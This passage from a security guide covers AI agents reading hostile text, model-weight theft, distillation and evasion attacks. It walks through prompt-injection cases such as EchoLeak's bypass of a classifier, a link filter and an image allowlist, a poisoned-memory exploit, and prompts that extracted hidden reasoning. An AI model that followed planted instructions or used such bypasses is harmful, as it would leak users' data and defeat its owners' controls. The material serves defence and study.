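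It also needs a comparison group of invented records that stay in the clinic's own system and never go to the provider. If someone uses a secret from one of those, the leak is probably inside the clinic.

The number of records and their timing both matter. If each planted record has a 1% chance that someone will steal and use it, 50 records give a 39% chance of at least one alarm and 200 give an 87% chance. The largest theft Dragos found took place in a few short periods, so 200 records sent in one afternoon could easily have missed it. Sending a few a day for several months would be better.

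Decoy credentials can raise an alarm quickly. ai.rud.is (2026) describes a thief who tried stolen decoy AWS credentials ten seconds after they were issued. Organisations that write their own software can also plant decoys in the systems that build it, and the newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from the security company Tracebit that does this.

If a link is opened but nothing else happens, the clinic should ask the provider whether a scanner opened it, and why the address was in a system that the provider said would keep nothing. If someone uses a key or writes to an invented patient, the clinic should stop sending notes that day, replace any real passwords that appeared in earlier prompts, and start identifying which real patients' notes were sent the same way.

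## Limiting the damage when an AI agent reads hostile text

Decoy records help a clinic find out who has read its outgoing prompts. Incoming text is also a risk, because anyone who can write to an agent can try to give it instructions.

Suppose Ana, an office manager, has an email assistant that can read her inbox, search her files and send messages. A stranger writes to ask about hiring a meeting room. The message ends with a request, in white text on a white background, for any assistant handling the mail to send the guest list for Friday's staff dinner to the stranger's address. The leak then takes five steps.

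1. Ana asks the assistant to summarise her new mail.
2. The model's output calls the tool that reads mail. The surrounding program fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input, including the hidden sentence.
3. The model predicts its next output from all of this text. Usually that is a summary, but sometimes it is a search for the guest list, followed by a call to the sending tool with the stranger's address.
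4. The program carries out the call. It runs under Ana's login, and a call prompted by the stranger looks the same as one prompted by Ana.
5. The model writes the summary, and Ana notices nothing unless she checks her sent mail.

This is indirect prompt injection. The fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over, because a language model receives commands and text in one stream. Checking input against a fixed format, another standard defence, doesn't work for ordinary prose, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*. The owner has much more control over step 4, because the program that carries out tool calls is conventional software.

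### From EchoLeak to poisoned memory

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and showed that one email could make Copilot leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything.

The attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at the AI, so the researchers worded the instructions in their email as a routine request to the human recipient. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, and its answer included a web address with sensitive details added to the end. A filter was supposed to remove such links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers made the link an image, which the chat window loaded automatically, so the employee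 didn't have to click it. The window accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data was sent out from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the request in its own logs.

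Criminals have since stolen money this way. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who posted a Morse code prompt on X that led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000.

Four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces them to a shared weakness. One team, at Manifold Security, showed that any extension installed in a browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had clicked, so six lines of code could fake the click. This is a conventional software bug that needs no hostile text, but it was serious because the assistant already had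 access to the user's accounts. Manifold rated it critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

The July attacks also included poisoned memory. An agent with memory saves notes, such as a user's preferred airline, and adds them to the model's input in later sessions, so an attacker who plants a false note once can affect many sessions. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app that made the app send a copy of every later conversation to his server. Starting a new chat doesn't remove such a note, and the page that planted it may be gone by the time the note does harm. An owner can record the source of each note and block saving in any session where the agent has read outside text, but then the agent won't save some useful information, such as a delivery date in a supplier's email.

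### How much hostile text is on the web

Google's security blog reported a 32% rise in malicious prompt injections on the web, a figure that has been widely repeated. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. They used Gemini to sort the results and then checked them by hand. Many hits were articles about prompt injection. Others were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete the user's files, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

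The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Many of the injections were harmless, such as notices meant to catch bots. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and less often when its structure was left intact. These results are a reason not to strip pages to plain text, which developers often do to save tokens.

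Neither count is much help in estimating the risk to a particular company. In the EchoLeak scenario, the attacker sends one email to one victim, and a scan of the public web would not find that email.

### What the AI tool did in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies. Binance published its account on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the sequence of events.

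In June, an employee on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who was on the team. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code as part of interviews for a fake job. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

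Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a warning that the theft was the first of a wave of AI attacks, but that was four days before Binance explained what had happened. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the theft to the June download, when the employee was looking for an AI coding tool. AI was only the bait in that download, and a malicious advertisement could have offered any popular program. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used the internal tool to take control of the wallets, but the article's timeline makes the narrower claim that the tool helped them reach the developers' systems.

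Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal considers the victim's own AI tool the only new element in the attack and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model."

The timeline supports Segal, since the AI tool helped with one of several steps, though an important one. The case is also weak evidence about indirect prompt injection, because intruders who control an employee's computer can type requests to the tool as that employee and don't need to hide instructions in a document. Any company with an internal agent should therefore ask what an intruder could do with the agent from the least protected laptop that has access to it.

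### Success rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic publishes detailed figures on how often prompt injection works against its models. The table includes the number of attempts allowed in each test.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 100 per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
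| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's page on browser defences and gives the share of all individual attacks that worked. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The last two rows come from The Decoder and use a test by Gray Swan, an outside security company. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

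Rates from different tests are hard to compare. For example, Opus 4.8 did worse in coding tests than the older Opus 4.6, possibly because it faced stronger attacks.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attacker can spread those attempts across 100 companies that use the same assistant by sending one email to each, so each company sees only one odd message.

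Real attempts are not fully independent. By the same formula, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would pass 78% after eight attempts, but against Opus 4.6 it took 200 attempts to reach 78%. Attacks probably succeed almost at once in some scenarios and almost never in others. The formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker who repeats similar tricks, and may underestimate that of one who learns from each failure. For Opus 5, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt if attempts were independent. That would give 13% over 100 attempts and 74% over 1,000, which is a plausible number of attempts against an insurer that receives 10,000 letters a day.

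### Listing what the agent can read, reach and send

A leak like Ana's needs three things: text from a stranger, access to something private, and a way to send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In October 2025, Meta published a similar rule for its own developers: an agent should have at most two of three powers in one session unless a person supervises it. Meta's version of the third power also includes changing things, so the rule covers payments too.

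The designer starts by listing what the agent can read, what it can reach, and what it can send or change. The third list is the easiest to get wrong. Copilot had no tool for sending email, but it could send data out by displaying an image. Links, image previews, calendar invitations and shared documents all belong on the third list.

Next, the designer removes at least one of the three. Few useful agents can give up any of them completely, so dividing the work into tasks with separate permissions helps. The insurer's claims assistant could become three agents.

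| Task | Reads | Can reach | Can send or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming letters | One letter from a stranger | Nothing else | One of six labels |
| Draft a reply | The letters in one claim | That claim's file and the policy documents | A draft for staff, with links and images switched off |
| Pay claims | Entries made by staff | The payment system | Payments up to £2,000, to the account on file |

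A hostile letter can make the first agent choose the wrong label, or make the second write a misleading draft that staff might miss. The letter never reaches the third agent. The drawback is that no single assistant can both read a letter and settle the claim, so a person has to make the entry in between.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version of this approach on 97 office-style tasks with planted injections. Before the agent read any outside text, a filter chose the tools the task needed and removed the rest. With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time, and the agent did about as well on ordinary tasks as it did without it. The filter couldn't help in 17% of the test cases, because the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. Ana's assistant has the same problem whenever she asks it to answer her mail.

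### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

For tasks like that, a designer can separate the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted text. Willison proposed this in 2023, and a team from Google and ETH Zurich developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025.

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. The second reads the untrusted text and can summarise it or pick out a name, but has no tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each call. If Ana asks for a summary of her mail, the program contains no step that sends anything, and a sentence in an email can't add one.

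*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity: the agent makes only the tool calls allowed by a plan, which is fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan runs. It can also change the values in a call, such as the recipient when the plan is to email whoever a document names as the contact. Someone has to write the rules meant to prevent that.

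The protection can fail when agents give work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications over Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicants' database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data safely. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated that request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data out. The team shows that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted text.

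The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure probably understates the danger from an attacker who targets the handover between agents, as in the Slack example.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the two as comparable. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or reword prompts, because it has to write a whole program for each request. Multi-CaMeL reduces usefulness further, though only modestly with the strongest of the five models tested. Another successor to CaMeL,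 *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

### Asking a person first

The last step is to have a person approve any action that can't be undone. This works only if the reviewer gets few enough requests to read each one. Suppose the insurer's agents propose 400 emails and 60 payments a day, and each takes 30 seconds to check. Checking everything would take nearly four hours, and the reviewer would soon start approving requests without reading them. Checking only the payments would take half an hour.

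Confining an agent to certain files and network addresses reduces how often it has to ask for permission, because it no longer needs to ask about actions that can't cause harm outside those limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that doing this cut permission requests from its coding agent by 84% in its own use.

The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the document that led to the request. Conventional software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a hostile letter can also influence an explanation written by the model.

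The insurer can test the limits by planting harmless instructions in a few invented letters each month that ask the agent to write to an address the insurer controls. The limits have failed if a message arrives at that address or if the logs show a tool call unrelated to the user's request. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, the insurer also needs the provider's logs, as ShadowLeak showed.

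### Better models or tighter limits

Some developers hope that training will make most of these restrictions unnecessary. The rates in the table are falling quickly, and Anthropic's report on Opus 5 lists prompt injection among its largest safety gains. A well-trained model also loses none of its usefulness. It can handle requests that CaMeL's planner can't, such as "do what the client asks in this email", where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text and judge which ones are sensible.

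However, a low attack success rate in a test applies only to the attacks tested, and published defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Google uses several layers of defence in its Workspace products and employs people to keep looking for new attacks, which suggests that it doesn't consider the model's own resistance sufficient. Restricting an agent's tools works however clever the hostile text is, because an agent that has no way to make payments can't be tricked into making one.

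Restrictions can also fail. EchoLeak used an approved site, and the Slack attack exploited a gap between protected agents. Designers can find and close gaps like these, as Microsoft did, but nobody can list all the sentences that will mislead a model.

On present evidence, the insurer should use the most resistant model it can afford and still set permissions as if the next hostile letter will succeed. The model affects how often attacks work, and the permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. This matters most where the insurer uses a small model to save money, since small models most often followed instructions in hostile web pages. A small model is fine for sorting letters if it can only output a label.

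### Identities and permissions that agents still lack

A single company can do most of this with its own software. It gets harder when an agent works with other companies' systems, because the companies need a common way to state who the agent is and what it may do.

Ana's assistant acts under her login, so the mail server can't distinguish the assistant's messages from hers. If the assistant misbehaves, the quickest way to stop it may be to lock her out as well. An agent should have its own identity, linked to the person it works for, with permissions that cover one task and then expire. The insurer can already give each of its agents a separate account, which would at least let an investigator looking into a theft distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

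Some of the technology for limiting an agent's permissions already exists. OAuth, the standard that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password, gives a program a token with limited rights. The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, adopted OAuth in 2025. But the rights are usually broad, such as "send mail", when an agent may only need to answer one person this afternoon. Permissions for payments can be narrower. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the buyer signs a statement of what the agent may purchase, and the seller can check it.

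Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, asked for comments, and started a wider initiative on agent standards. The concept paper is still far from anything a buyer could write into a contract.

Agents also need a shared way to mark which parts of a message came from an untrusted source. Multi-CaMeL provides one for agents that all use it. When the insurer's agent passes a claimant's words to a repair company's agent, the marking will survive only if both companies' suppliers have adopted the same format.

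## Preventing the theft and copying of models

The insurer's greatest risk is what an attacker could do through its assistant. A company that develops leading models also has to protect the models themselves, which it can lose in three ways.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy or ban its users, and nobody can take the file back. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked.

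A competitor can imitate a model by sending it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The competitor can do this through user accounts, without breaking into the developer's systems, but the resulting copy is imperfect. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is only about distilling someone else's model without permission.

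The know-how behind a model can also leak. A rival that learns a better training method can use it in every later model. The method may be short enough to explain in one conversation, so an engineer who changes jobs can pass it on without copying a file.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. The routes range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each route. Eight routes are probably usable by states but not by criminals or insiders.

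Each security level matches the class of attacker it should stop, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop in most cases | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; encryption whenever they move; monitoring of copies; outside security tests |
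| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware; eight layers |

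Higher security levels require more layers of defence because stronger attackers hold more zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. At SL4, a developer has to assume some of its defences have already failed. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so guarding a building doesn't protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on a test server.

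RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The last two rows of the table are therefore informed guesses.

Outsiders have little evidence for placing a particular developer on this scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is close to SL3. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), estimates that most leading developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels, but this is a cautious judgement that is not based on an inspection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could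 yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. For now, it is safest to assume that a state determined to get a leading model's weights could do so.

### How long it takes to move two terabytes

The size of a large model lets its owner slow a theft by limiting the speed of outgoing connections. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief needs 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, to copy them out. If the owner limits the connection to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days.

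During those 18.5 days, someone might notice a steady flow of data to an unfamiliar address. A security team that reviewed its traffic weekly would catch the thief with at most 38% of the file. If nobody reviews the traffic, the limit only slows the theft.

A thief can also shorten the transfer by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which cuts it from 18.5 days to 4.6 with some loss of quality. Sending the original weights over ten separate routes at ten megabits per second each would take less than two days, so the limit has to apply to the site's total traffic. An intruder who controls the software that enforces the limit can switch it off, which is why RAND wants it enforced in hardware at SL4. Limiting network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

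RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such bandwidth limits. Some considered them very useful with almost no downside, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive for legitimate users. The disruption depends on how much data the service sends. At about four bytes per token, a limit of ten megabits per second allows some 300,000 tokens of plain text every second, ignoring network overhead. A service that produces video, or has many millions of users at one site, would need a far higher limit, which would protect it less.

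### Protecting know-how

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this estimate to show how valuable know-how is. A rival who stole a year's worth of methods could do with one computer what had previously taken almost three.

They define five levels of protection for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, and list 44 ways these insights can leak. The levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Many leaks happen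 without spying, when researchers give talks or meet friends from other companies.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and computer only the know-how needed for the job. The two lowest levels require little more than good security practice. The third adds a divided network, checks on insiders and formal rules for classifying information. At the top two levels, a developer might need shielded rooms and government-style vetting, and might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

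Those restrictions could slow the research they are meant to protect. Researchers who can't discuss their results will repeat each other's mistakes, and some will leave for a company with fewer rules. A developer can sensibly choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its know-how. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting know-how has limited value if the weights are easy to steal.

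### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

The first large disclosure of the year was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that create accounts in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

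In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave totals for five. The daily averages in the table are those totals divided by the length of each period.

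| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one reseller's network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
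| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller than Alibaba's in total, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The period covered by Alibaba's 151 million overlaps with that of the 29 million in the June letter. Alibaba's traffic may have surged over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba later.

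Most of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the text that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of this text, along with an encrypted reference that lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning in the next turn. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another company tried more than 12,000 prompts, each with a different trick, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

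Some of the prompts came from people who did not know Claude was involved. Over ten days, Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. One customer's requests included working passwords for several large Chinese companies. Prompts sent to a model company, like those sent to a reseller, may therefore go to a company the customer has never dealt with.

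US security agencies made similar accusations in September in a joint advisory on distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, five of which were also on Anthropic's list, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They place DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

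China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang covered the June letter for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven companies.

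Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the US limits on selling them chips. It attributed the accounts partly by using technical records that outsiders can't inspect, although it says other companies saw some of the same activity. The volumes also don't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

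### How much ability a copy gains

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8 itself to measure the value of hiding the model's reasoning. A student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. One trained on summaries scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. The total gain from distillation is unknown without the student's score before training. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on them, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over.

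OpenAI found a similar result for coding and security work, where student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. It has since made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's software now drops the reasoning that followed it, so the customer can't change the context and ask the model to explain its earlier reasoning. Anthropic has introduced a similar rule. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data.

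These figures measure how much text leaks, but a competitor may not need much. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation. A real competitor would go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. After this step, some defences that had looked effective no longer worked. Students trained on data easily available to any customer improved as much as students trained on the full hidden reasoning. The 8.6 points may therefore shrink or vanish once the competitor finishes training. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a competitor to reconstruct the reasoning even roughly.

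Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who run agents need to read it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

### What a developer should do

To protect a model from theft, the developer first finds every copy of the weights, including those in backups, test systems and researchers' accounts, because the later steps can protect only the copies it knows about. It then deletes the copies it doesn't need and moves the rest to a few monitored servers.

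Next, the developer cuts the number of people who can copy the weights. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of a login. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 63% with 1,000 such people and 2% with 20. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to people numbering in the low tens, while others thought that neither feasible nor necessary. Most researchers need to run or fine-tune a model but never need the file itself, so software that does these jobs for them settles much of the disagreement.

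The servers that hold the weights should be able to contact only a short list of addresses. The developer should also limit their total outbound traffic and set an alarm to go off well below that limit. Staff with access need background checks, a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and a safe way to report an attempt to recruit them. The developer should log their use of the weights and tell them so. The approvals and logs also help against outsiders, because an intruder with a stolen login looks like an insider.

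To detect bulk querying, developers have to compare accounts with each other. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one every 100 seconds. A busy programmer's coding agent could make as many, so a limit per account would either miss the campaign or block legitimate customers. Signs of a coordinated campaign include shared payment methods, synchronised timing, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and thousands of variations on one prompt. Developers can also share these signs with each other and with cloud companies, since a distiller who loses access to one model moves to another.

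When a group of accounts looks suspicious, the developer can block it, demand proof of identity or change its answers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to make them less useful for training. This is the riskiest choice because an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a blocked customer can complain. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million. 许 reports that Anthropic has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning distillers away, so a developer short of money has a reason to search for them less thoroughly.

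Finally, the developer needs a plan for responding to a theft. The plan should name who can cut off the servers at any hour without waiting for a meeting. Investigators will need to find out which model the thief took and how much of it, so the developer must store the traffic logs where the thief can't alter them. The developer should assume the thief will remove the model's refusals, and tell the government and other developers what the model can do without them. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the companies whose software it can break into need to know the same day.

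The developer can test these defenses by hiring a team to try to steal the weights, and by storing a fake weights file that no employee has any reason to open. An attempt to read the fake file is a sign that someone is looking for the real one. The insurer needs to do much less. Its fine-tuned weights may contain pieces of claimants' letters, so it should protect them as it does the letters, which for most insurers means SL2.

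### Is expensive protection worth it?

Some people doubt that heavy spending on security is worthwhile if a determined state could still defeat it. RAND's own findings support this doubt. Some of its experts thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states, and a state that already has zero-days and trained staff spends little extra on one more attack.

Even the most capable states can run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a developer that can stop all other attacks is safe from most attackers. Criminals and disgruntled employees are also less likely than a state to keep a stolen model to themselves. Against a state, protection can still force the attacker to use a valuable zero-day exploit, risk exposing a recruited employee or spend months on the theft. By then the developer may have a better model. This is a reason to prefer broad protection over one strong barrier,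 since a state will take the easiest route left.

Others object that anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind the leading models. If the gap is six months, protecting a model's weights keeps its abilities from an attacker for only about six months.

A six-month gap may give software companies enough time to use a model to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers have one as good. Anthropic's September report found no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public couldn't use, so limiting access can keep some abilities from competitors. The gap may be short partly because of copying. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If they are right, better protection would lengthen the gap, but the results of Javaheri and colleagues suggest that distillation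 will be hard to stop for any model on public sale.

The objection is still a reason for developers to focus spending on protecting their newest models, especially those they haven't released. They can relax the restrictions on an old model once an open one matches it in tests. For a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into thousands of companies, SL3 is a reasonable minimum now. Developers should also begin the parts of SL4 that take years, such as new hardware and buildings, before they have a model that needs them.

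## Testing whether a defence holds against hostile inputs

A filter for hostile letters, a chatbot's refusals and a detector for users trying to distil a model all depend on a model classifying its input correctly. In an evasion attack, someone searches for an input that the model misclassifies. A useful test of a defence measures how hard it is to find such an input.

### The simplest evasion attack

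Suppose a factory uses a camera and a model to reject bad welds, and a supplier wants its bad welds to pass. Ian Goodfellow and others published the simplest method in 2015:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the photograph, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how much the error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each of these values is positive or negative, so the attacker brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, ε, whichever way increases the error.

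These small changes add up. A 100-by-100 photograph has 10,000 pixels. In a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, changing every pixel by 1% of its range, which a person would barely notice, can move the score as far as switching 100 average pixels from black to white.

The supplier can't edit the camera's picture, so it would need marks on the metal that work in varying light. That is harder, but physical attacks have succeeded. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the oncoming lane.

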